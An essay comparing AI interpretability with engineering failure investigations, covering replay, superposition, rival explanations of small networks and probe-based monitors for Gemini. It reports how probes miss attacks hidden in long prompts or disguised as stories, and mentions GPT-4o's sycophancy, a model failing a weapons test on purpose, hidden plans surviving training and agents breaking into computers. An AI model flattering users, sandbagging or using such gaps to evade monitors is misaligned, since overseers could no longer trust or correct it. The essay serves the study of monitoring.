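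Suppose a rocket explodes, and engineers think a broken strut and a leaking pipe are equally likely to be responsible, so the odds are 1:1. If either fault would certainly have made the rocket explode, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:1. The engineers learn from the explosion that something was wrong, but not which of the two faults is more likely.

Now suppose a sensor recorded a sudden fall in helium pressure, and that this happens in 90% of strut failures but only 10% of leaks. The reading is nine times as likely if the strut broke, so the odds become 9:1. The probability that the strut broke is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%.

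If the engineers have the number but no idea what it measures, they cannot say how likely it was under either cause. Perhaps the sensor was wired correctly and the answer is 90%. Perhaps somebody reversed it, so that the same number favours a leak and the answer is 10%. An engineer who finds these equally believable should average them, which takes her back to 50%. Partial knowledge helps partially:

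| Confidence that the sensor was wired correctly, rather than reversed | Probability that the strut broke |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% |

She could instead pick a likelihood ratio that felt right, and it would change her opinion, but she couldn't justify the change to a colleague who had picked a different one.

The theorem also explains the results of the real investigations. On CRS-7, the telemetry and ground tests strongly favoured a loose helium bottle over a boiling pipe, but the likelihood ratio between a flawed bolt and a badly installed one was probably close to 1. For Mars Polar Lander, suppose there was a 10% chance that something destroyed it before it fired its engines, and that the software mistake was certain to destroy it otherwise. The lander would then have been silent in either case, so its silence leaves the probabilities at 10% and 90%. The board's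 confidence in the software explanation came almost entirely from what it learned on the ground about the software and the sensors, and could not exceed its confidence that the lander had survived the earlier part of the descent.

An observation is useful if people can justify how probable it would be under each cause. The theorem does not require the observation to come from inside the machine, or even from the machine that failed. In one aviation case, for example, investigators found the cause without internal readings.

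### The Comet in the water tank

The de Havilland Comet, a British jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet registered G-ALYP broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Investigators had no recording of what happened inside it.

UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes* relates that engineers made fifty structural modifications to the other Comets without knowing the cause, and the aircraft returned to service. About two weeks later, another one crashed near Naples. The modifications evidently didn't fix whatever destroyed the second aircraft. This supports the first premise well, that designs improve when engineers find the causes of failures.

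Metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, was an obvious possibility for the Comet, whose cabin was pressurised on every flight. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry* (1955), de Havilland believed that a cabin which survived twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. Regulators and other experts agreed, and the Comet had passed that test. The test result was accurate, but they were wrong to conclude from it that the cabin would withstand thousands of smaller loads.

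Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it. (Water barely compresses, so a cabin filled with it splits when it fails instead of bursting violently, as it would with compressed air.) Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* reports that the fuselage failed at the corner of a window after 3,060 pressure cycles, and that investigators then began to focus on fatigue. Searchers later found a piece of the Elba wreckage with the "unmistakable fingerprint of fatigue" where the break-up had begun. By the end of August 1954, they had recovered about 70% of the aircraft with the help of underwater television cameras, according to FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

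The tank test showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet of that age, and the wreckage connected this to the Elba accident. The court concluded that the cabin was the first part of the aircraft to fail, that it failed in the same basic way as the cabin in the tank, and that the aircraft's other known defects played no part (the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the court's conclusions). The case for this explanation is stronger than the case for the Mars Polar Lander explanation, because the lander's investigators had the equivalent of the tank test but no wreckage.

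The Naples crash shows how much the wreckage mattered. The same investigators were studying the same model of aircraft, but the sea was too deep for salvage. Hansard's *HC Deb 16 February 1955 vol 537 cc388-92* (1955) records the minister telling Parliament that the court could not give a definite cause for the crash, though it thought fatigue was consistent with what little it knew.

The Comet investigators relied on measurements of the pressure in the tank and on their understanding of what that pressure did to metal. They identified the cause even though they took those measurements months after the accident, on another aircraft.

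### A flattering chatbot

AI developers have also diagnosed a failure without internal readings, though less convincingly. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks. Automated tests generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

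To explain the behaviour, OpenAI looked at what it had changed in training. The update had added a new reward signal, or score for the model's answers, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

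OpenAI does not mention activations or probes in its account. It diagnosed the problem from the model's behaviour, the list of changes and some knowledge of what people tend to reward. It called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The caution was appropriate because the update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. To separate the effects of even three changes completely, a developer would have to train and compare eight models, one for each combination. OpenAI does not describe doing so. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the account to a good report on a service outage, which is fair, but no outside team published a second analysis of the evidence, whereas NASA did for CRS-7.

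OpenAI's immediate repair did not depend on the diagnosis. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and then spent about a day restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The diagnosis matters more for the next update. If the thumbs-up signal was responsible, OpenAI could reduce its weight, but if the cause was some interaction with memory, that change might not prevent a recurrence. OpenAI also decided to test future models for sycophancy, which should detect a recurrence whatever the cause. In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods.

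### Running a failure again

OpenAI could restore the old model quickly because a model's weights are a file, which developers can copy and keep. If they have also kept the input that preceded a failure, they can give it to the same model again, which is called replay. Rocket engineers can replay software, as the Ariane 5 investigators did, but not an exploded rocket. The Comet investigators could only approximate this by testing another aircraft until it failed.

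Replay lets developers change one thing at a time. Suppose a chatbot praises a terrible business plan, and it does so again in 60 of 100 replays. The developers could remove its memory of earlier conversations and run it another 100 times. If it praised the plan 58 times, memory made little difference in this case, but if it did so only 10 times, memory was probably important. They would have learned this without knowing what any number inside the model meant. (They can also replay the conversation while altering the model's activations, as Transluce did with its mistake about 9.11 and 9.9.)

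Replay can supply the missing likelihoods for a Bayesian analysis. Rocket engineers often calculate from physics how probable a reading is under each cause. AI developers seldom have a theory that lets them do this, but they can sometimes run the model many times under each condition and count how often the reading appears. This is an advantage over rocketry that the telemetry argument tends to leave out.

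Rerunning a language model on the same input may not reproduce a failure, because these models usually choose each word partly at random. If a failure occurs in 1 run out of 1,000, developers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. The problem is worse for an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by taking many actions. If an agent has a 99% chance of repeating each of 200 choices, its chance of repeating all of them is about 13%. Developers can reduce the randomness by reusing the random numbers from the original run, but only if they were already recording them when the failure occurred.

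An agent's surroundings also change. It may have read a website that somebody has since edited, or exchanged messages with other agents that were making random choices. Developers can replay the model, but they can't recreate everything it interacted with. This is a serious difficulty for incidents like those of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. If developers have saved copies of everything the model received, they can feed it those, but the saved responses no longer apply once the model does something different from the first time.

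Some failures have a rare trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a particular combination of files. Replay works well when developers have saved the exact input. It can also help them find the trigger, because they can delete parts of the input until the failure stops. If they have only a complaint that the model once did something strange, they must search an enormous number of possible inputs.

Developers also can't replay a failure they haven't noticed. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, although OpenAI's tests had missed it. But users might not complain about a model that gave slightly biased financial advice or left a subtle weakness in a program it wrote. An internal reading could alert developers to such a failure before any harm was visible, but only if they already knew which reading to watch.

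A replay can show that memory makes a particular model more sycophantic, but it can't show whether training on a thumbs-up signal did, because it starts with a model that has already finished training. To find out, developers have to train another model without the signal, which for a large model may cost far more than rerunning the original.

### The premise that survives

The Mars Polar Lander and Comet failures support the weaker form of the second premise, that internal readings help engineers find causes but are not essential. By Bayes' theorem, engineers can identify a cause only to the extent that they have observations and can justify how probable those observations would be under each candidate cause. Such observations can come from internal readings whose meaning is known, but also from wreckage, tests on copies and replay, so internal readings matter most when these other sources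 are missing.

Like the rocket chemists who gave up on unstable propellants, SpaceX and OpenAI acted without knowing the exact cause. SpaceX replaced a suspect part, and OpenAI went back to a model that had worked better. Both repairs were possible because the companies had already narrowed the search to a particular part or update. When investigators haven't narrowed the search enough, a repair can involve many changes, as it did with the Comet's fifty modifications.

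For AI, most of the telemetry argument still holds under the weaker premise when different causes could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can help to build a weapon. It may lack the ability, or it may be failing on purpose. Both would produce wrong answers, so the answers do little to show which explanation is right, even if the test is repeated a thousand times. Developers might be able to tell the two apart by changing the test, for instance by training the model on correct answers to similar questions and checking whether its score jumps. But if the score stays low, they may still not know whether the model lacks the ability or the training failed to bring it out. A reading from inside the model would help only if they could justify their interpretation of it.

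## Why complete access to a neural network's numbers is not yet a reading

A developer who runs a neural network can copy every number it computes, exactly and without disturbing the calculation, because each activation is already a number in the computer's memory. Rocket engineers have no comparable access. Even on the Falcon 9 that broke up in 2015, most points inside the rocket had no sensor, and every sensor adds some error. SpaceDaily quotes the computer scientist Mark Crovella as saying that researchers have "the equivalent of every neuron instrumented".

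Llama 3.1-8B, the small open model that Transluce studied, gives an idea of the volume. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through 32 layers. Each layer hands on a list of 4,096 numbers per token, a figure known as the model's width. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, the total is

32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 1,000 tokens ≈ 131 million numbers

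At two bytes each, these activations fill about 262 megabytes. This excludes the intermediate results within each layer, whose 14,336 neurons would add another 459 million numbers across the network. Developers don't have to store all this. If they keep the text and the weights, they can recompute the activations later, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

Recording a model's numbers is therefore nearly a solved problem for anyone who has the model, but interpreting them is not. A rocket's telemetry comes with a file that gives each measurement's position, name and conversion formula. Llama's developers know the position of every number, such as the 2,305th number in layer 17 for the 48th token, but nobody has written the names and formulas, because nobody decided what each number would represent.

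### How training assigns the roles

Training starts with random weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for an enormous amount of text. The adjustments depend only on how good the predictions are, so training does not favor a neuron with one clear function over a neuron with twenty muddled ones if the predictions are equally good.

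In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's description of AI systems as grown more than built. Developers choose the number of layers, the text and the training procedure, but they don't design the mechanisms that emerge from those choices, much as a gardener chooses the species, the soil and the trellis but not where each leaf will go.

The task a network is trained on doesn't determine which neuron does which job. If two neurons in the same layer were swapped, along with all their connections, the network would give the same answers. Two training runs that start from different random weights can therefore put the same job in different places. Researchers who work out what the 2,305th neuron does in one model can't assume that the 2,305th neuron in another does the same thing. A pressure sensor, by contrast, can go in the same place on every rocket of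 the same design.

Single neurons sometimes have clear roles. Amodei recounts that researchers who studied image-recognition networks between 2014 and 2020 found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. They could trace how the car neuron used the wheel neurons to detect wheels below the body of the car. When he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they found a few neurons like this, but the vast majority responded to an "incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts.

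### Three concepts in two numbers

Their name for this is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. A tiny example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has only two activations with which to represent dogs, Paris and tax:

| Subject of the text | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
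| Paris | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, the three subjects are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Activation 1 responds to all three, so no single label fits it. If its value is −0.5, the text could be about Paris or tax, and you need activation 2 to tell which.

Later layers of the network can still recover the subject. For each concept, they multiply the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and add the results. For a text about Paris, this gives

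dogs: (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5

Paris: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) ≈ 1

tax: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × 0.87) ≈ −0.5

If the network treats negative scores as zero, only Paris remains.

The scheme becomes less accurate as a text combines more subjects. A text about dogs in Paris produces the sum of two rows, (0.5, 0.87), which gives dogs and Paris a score of 0.5 each, the right concepts but at half strength. A text about a tax on dogs in Paris produces (0, 0), the same as a text about none of the three. Superposition is useful only because most texts involve few of the concepts a network can represent.

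Concepts overlap much less in larger networks. With 4,096 activations, two arrows pointing in random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, compared with a half in the example. If 100 other concepts are present, their overlaps partly cancel and add up to an error of around √100 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.16, which is small next to a true score of 1. A network can therefore represent far more concepts than it has activations. Amodei's company used sparse autoencoders, which search for such combinations of activations, to find more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

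A researcher could decode a real model's activations if she had the table for it, but she has only the recordings. With three concepts and two activations, she could plot enough texts to see three arrows, but she would still have to work out what each one represents. If all the texts about Paris in her sample were holiday guides, she might reasonably label the Paris arrow "travel". She would discover the mistake only when she tried a text about Paris that wasn't about travel, such as one about the city's sewers.

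### The "white box" dispute

Testers call a program a white box if they can see how it works inside, and a black box if they can see only what goes in and what comes out. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called neural networks white boxes because developers can read and change everything inside them. They contrasted this with raising children, where parents have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments because they can't calculate which changes to a child's brain would produce kindness.

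Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, replied that there is a "huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding what happens inside it. He regarded access to the weights as a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope. He also expected that if researchers came to understand AI systems, they would learn to make them much more capable before they learned to make them safe.

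Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood the essay. He wrote that its point about white boxes concerned how well developers can control a system by optimising its insides directly, and had almost nothing to do with interpretability. They can do this even if they have "no idea how the system functions internally". Gradient descent needs every weight and activation, but nobody has to know what any of them means. Dog breeders, with much cruder tools, changed their animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

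Pope and Belrose were therefore making a claim about repair. If they are right, developers can sometimes correct a failure without first interpreting the network or diagnosing the cause. This seriously challenges the telemetry argument. But developers have to notice the failure and score it before they can train against it, and Wentworth's worry applies if their scores reward a model for merely looking better.

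Belrose and Pope thought training would also remove some faults that nobody had noticed. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) quotes their claim that if an AI were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would tend to take apart the circuitry involved and reuse it to improve performance. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher much more pessimistic than they are, objected that people can have a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. In a comment on the post, Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire.

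The comparison with people doesn't settle much, since brains may learn quite differently from networks trained by gradient descent. If a plan never affects the model's answers during training, changing its weights would not directly improve any score, so gradient descent would remove the plan only if those weights were more useful for something else. Belrose and Pope assume they usually would be. That may be true of a large plan in a small network, but it is less obvious for a compact plan in a network with spare capacity.

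Byrnes suggested that everyone stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree on two facts. First, developers can view any of a language model's billions of weights and activations and adjust them by gradient descent, which nobody can do with a mouse or human brain. Second, if a model reliably answers "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, if an aeroplane tended to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly, and programmers who know Linux can often explain its odd behaviour in minutes.

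One commenter thought "decades" was too long and expected a rigorous theory and set of tools in less than ten years, provided developers didn't switch to models that work in entirely different ways. Methods built around one type of network may not suit its successor, whereas a calibrated pressure gauge keeps working when engineers redesign the rest of the engine.

### Whether the answer is in there to be found

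Goodfire does make the argument that Soares attributed to Belrose and Pope. It compares interpretability favourably with biology, where scientists have made great progress with imperfect measurements and indirect observations. Interpretability researchers have perfect access to their subject and can repeat an experiment as often as their resources allow. Goodfire cites some encouraging results. For example, it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. This is a particularly good test because biologists have worked out that tree without the model and can check the answer.

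In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They argue that biologists know more about living things than AI researchers know about AI, even though biologists can't read the position of every atom at will. If AI researchers have learned less despite far better access, their subject may be harder. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that biochemistry and neuroscience are much older and better funded. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time, so progress could be slow because the subject is hard or because few people study it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in optimism, but it concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.

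The two sides also have different standards for success. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to match the builders of the chess program Deep Blue, who knew each number's entire meaning and could predict with some confidence how changing it would affect the program. Interpretability researchers more often resemble a biochemist who thinks a certain protein may be involved in Parkinson's disease. The biochemist has found a real connection, but the protein could also do a dozen other things.

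Deep Blue's builders knew what each number in the program meant. That is a demanding standard for interpreting a neural network, but not an absurd one, since engineers expect the same of a pressure gauge. The builders still could not play chess as well as the program, and they generally had to run it to find out which move it would make. Likewise, a developer could know what every activation in a language model means and still be surprised by its answers.

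Yudkowsky and Soares describe Transluce's diagnosis of why a model said 9.11 was greater than 9.9 as one of the field's most impressive feats. The researchers could not have found the cause by talking to the model, because a model that made this mistake would give more reasons why 9.11 was greater.

The labels were still only associations, and superposition means that a position associated with dates could also contribute to other concepts. The researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses together, so the correction doesn't show which caused the mistake. It also doesn't show why training had linked decimal numbers to either of them. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, interpretability researchers usually study a model's activations, to learn what it is "thinking", more than its weights, which would help explain why.

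### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists have long hoped for recordings of the brain as complete as those AI developers already have of neural networks. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how useful such recordings would be by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' findings against the right answer.

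Another team had already dissolved the chip's packaging in acid, photographed its surface through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. This wiring diagram made possible a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and they could change anything in the simulation.

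They first disabled each transistor in turn to see whether the games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 1,565 made no difference. Their other methods relied on recordings of activity:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that were necessary for only one game | Transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of addition, that are not specific to a game |
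| Compare a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors whose activity closely followed brightness | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Distinctive rhythms in different regions | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Several influences between regions, some of them real | The method missed a real influence in Pitfall |
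| Reduce all the activity to six underlying patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip processes information |

These measurements were correct. The transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong, and their activity followed the brightness of the screen. But it would have been wrong to conclude that any transistor was specific to the game.

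An electrical engineering student would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and perhaps adds two stored numbers. A circuit called an adder does the addition. It is made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. This explanation connects several levels, so an engineer could use it to predict what the chip would do with a new program or to build a replacement for a broken part. The methods from neuroscience found patterns at one level without connecting them to the others.

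The study has limits as evidence about AI. Jonas and Kording warned against generalising from processors to brains, and interpretability researchers have developed methods specifically for neural networks. The experiments also covered only the startup of three games. Jonas and Kording thought the results would have been more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which code the chip ran, or had known to look for adders. They criticised the methods neuroscientists were using and did not claim that the chip was beyond understanding.

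Still, the study is a reason for caution about Transluce's demonstration, which used methods similar to the pixel comparison and the disabling of transistors, and both of those gave misleading results on the chip. Transluce's evidence is stronger because its intervention corrected a mistake, whereas disabling a transistor at most stopped a game from starting.

### Many explanations for one network

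In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether an explanation that fits a network perfectly is the only one that does, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One method works out "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs 1 if either is true.

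| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the last column could not tell which method a machine was using. The methods have different intermediate steps, so looking inside the machine should show which one it is using.

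Méloux and colleagues examined the network with two common interpretability methods. They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and then asked which logical step each neuron in a circuit could represent. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible methods of computing XOR and searching for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match if the outputs agreed when the researchers changed a step in the method and made the corresponding change in the network. Both methods matched the network perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different ways.

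Suppose a neuron's activation equals A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. If a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron represents "A or B", but with a threshold of 1.5 it represents "A and B". Even with a perfect recording of the activation, both labels fit every case.

Some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore be alternative descriptions of the same mechanism, much as one thermometer can be marked in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But Méloux and colleagues had excluded trivial relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1, and they considered most of the explanations incompatible. Selecting for simplicity also left more than one explanation.

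The problem grew with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four functions. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

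All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not occur in larger networks, but argue that anyone who believes this should show why. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, which may constrain them more than six logical functions constrained the small networks. But researchers can't search a language model exhaustively, so they could easily find one explanation that fits and never discover the others.

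A practical engineer might not mind several explanations, provided each lets her predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But an engineer can check all four possible input pairs of an XOR network, whereas a language model has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. Two explanations could therefore fit every conversation that developers had examined and still predict different behaviour in the next one.

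## Probes and learned features as instruments

Rival explanations matter less to researchers who want to know only one thing about a network. Engineers can use a pressure gauge to tell whether the pressure in an engine is too high, even though the gauge doesn't explain how the engine works. A probe similarly gives a number for a property researchers chose in advance, such as whether someone is asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack.

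### From activations to a score

To build a probe for such requests, developers collect a few thousand requests and label each one 1 if it asks for help with an attack and 0 if it doesn't. They run the language model on all of them and save the activations at one layer, often near the middle. They then fit a direction, w, a list with one weight for each activation, and an offset, b, a single number that moves every score up or down.

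The score for a new request is each activation multiplied by its weight, all added together, plus the offset. A real layer has thousands of activations, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

activations = (0.8, −0.2, 1.1)

w = (1.0, 0.5, 2.0) and b = −2.0

score = (0.8 × 1.0) + (−0.2 × 0.5) + (1.1 × 2.0) − 2.0 = 0.9

A standard formula, the logistic function, converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

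probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.9) ≈ 0.71

Finally, the developers choose a threshold. If it is 0.5, the probe flags this request, but if it is 0.8, the request passes.

The fitting procedure changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activation that the weight multiplies. Suppose the label for this request is 0, so the probability of 0.71 is much too high. One small step changes w to about (0.94, 0.51, 1.92) and b to about −2.07, which lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.69. The procedure repeats this over all the examples until further changes stop helping. If the request was really an attack and was mislabelled, the same step makes the probe worse.

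### Labels in place of a standard weight

Building a probe resembles calibrating a sensor, stage by stage:

| Stage | Pressure sensor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for comparison | A known weight on a piston of known area | Labels from people or from another AI model |
| Raw signal | A voltage | The activations at one layer |
| Conversion | A formula from the calibration | The direction w and the offset b |
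| Result | 245 bar | A probability of 0.71 |
| Alarm | A limit based on what the chamber can withstand | A threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms |

The largest difference, in the first row, is that a label records somebody's judgement, while the force of a weight on a piston doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) relied on cybersecurity experts to label many of the examples in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's study of probes for its Gemini models, but still suspected that wrong labels explained some of their probes' apparent errors.

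Deception is harder to label than hacking because labelling it requires knowing what the model was trying to do, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can get around this by telling a model to lie and labelling those answers deceptive. But a probe trained on those answers might detect the instruction to lie instead of the lying, in which case it would miss a model that lied without instructions. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others as evidence that probes can reliably detect deceptive intent. Any such result can be no more reliable than the researchers' method of deciding which answers were deceptive.

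It therefore helps to ask three separate questions about a probe:

- Does it predict the label? Researchers can check this on labelled examples that they kept out of the fitting.
- Does it track the intended concept in new settings? They can check this on examples of a different kind, such as longer conversations or requests in disguise.
- Does the model use what the probe tracks? To find out, they have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

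Good results on one test of a probe don't guarantee good results on another. A probe for angry emails might predict its labels perfectly by tracking exclamation marks, then miss an angry email that has none. A better probe might recognise anger in any style even though anger doesn't affect the model's reply.

### A probe that missed 99% of attacks

The Gemini study is mainly about how probes perform in new settings. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using mostly short examples. They then tested the probes on several kinds of request that differed from the training examples. In one test, they hid attacks among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. In another, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each attack as part of a story.

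The table gives some of their results, with a language model that they asked to classify the same requests for comparison:

| Monitor | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed disguised attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe that adds up the highest token scores | 9.5% | 0% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
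| Probe that uses the highest-scoring run of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The plain linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because it gave each token a score and then averaged the scores. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack.

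Using the highest score instead would catch this attack easily, but it would also cause false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine such tokens and will nearly always trigger an alarm. The probe the researchers selected for further study averages the scores in each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so a single stray token has less effect.

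All these probes read activations from the same model, and another probe found 97% of the attacks, so the linear probe failed even though the activations contained information about most of them. Like Ariane 5's alignment software after lift-off, the linear probe was working outside the conditions that suited it. Engineers usually know the range over which a pressure gauge is accurate, but nobody has a list of all the ways future requests might differ from a probe's training examples.

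Training on long prompts also fixed most of the problem. One probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the attacks in long prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much. Disguised attacks were harder to detect. The selected probe missed 42% of them, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth.

The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that made the fewest errors on a separate set of examples. This is sensible for a product, but it doesn't show whether the versions agree with one another, which Regnault required of his thermometers. If 100 probes with similar error rates flag different requests, "the probability of an attack according to the probe" depends on which probe is used, however good the best one is.

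Despite these problems, Google has put such probes into the public version of Gemini. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the same request, because Gemini has already computed the activations the probe reads.

### Why most alarms can be false

A probe that watches ordinary traffic has to find something rare. Suppose that it catches 95% of deceptive responses, raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and that 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. For a million responses, the numbers are:

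| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |

The share of alarms that are true is

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Someone who checked every alarm would read about 105 honest responses for each deceptive one. An alarm is strong evidence, because it is 95 times as likely for a deceptive response as for an honest one. But it only raises the odds of deception from 1:9,999 to about 1:105.

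A probe's output probability can mislead for the same reason. If half of the examples used to fit the probe in the earlier calculation were attacks, its output of 0.71 applies only when half of all requests are attacks. If only 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, the same score implies a probability of about 1 in 4,000.

Rocket investigators seldom have this problem, because they start work after a failure. If AI developers already thought a particular response was as likely to be deceptive as not, an alarm from the same probe would raise the odds of deception from 1:1 to 95:1, a probability of about 99%. A probe that is too weak to monitor all of a model's traffic could therefore still help developers investigate a known failure.

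This advantage is probably smaller in practice, since suspicious cases also cause more false alarms. The selected Gemini probe flagged 91.4% of short attacks, 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a famous data breach happened. A short attack is therefore about 130 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary coding request, but only about 14 times as likely as a harmless cybersecurity question.

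Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed attacks. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. These weights partly explain how the linear probe could miss 99% of the attacks in long prompts and still have an overall error of only about 6%. Somebody who wanted to catch a model planning a disaster would presumably choose very different weights.

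A second check helps more. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, and its errors were unrelated to the first monitor's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be true. But if the same odd phrases caused errors in both monitors, the second would add little, like the backup unit on Ariane 5. In the Gemini study, a probe classified the clear cases and the uncertain ones went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but both error estimates were uncertain enough that Flash may have been just as accurate.

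### Finding features without labels

Researchers have to think of a property before they can build a probe for it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o, so it probably had no probe for sycophancy either. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features that nobody has labelled. A feature is a direction in the activations that may correspond to a concept.

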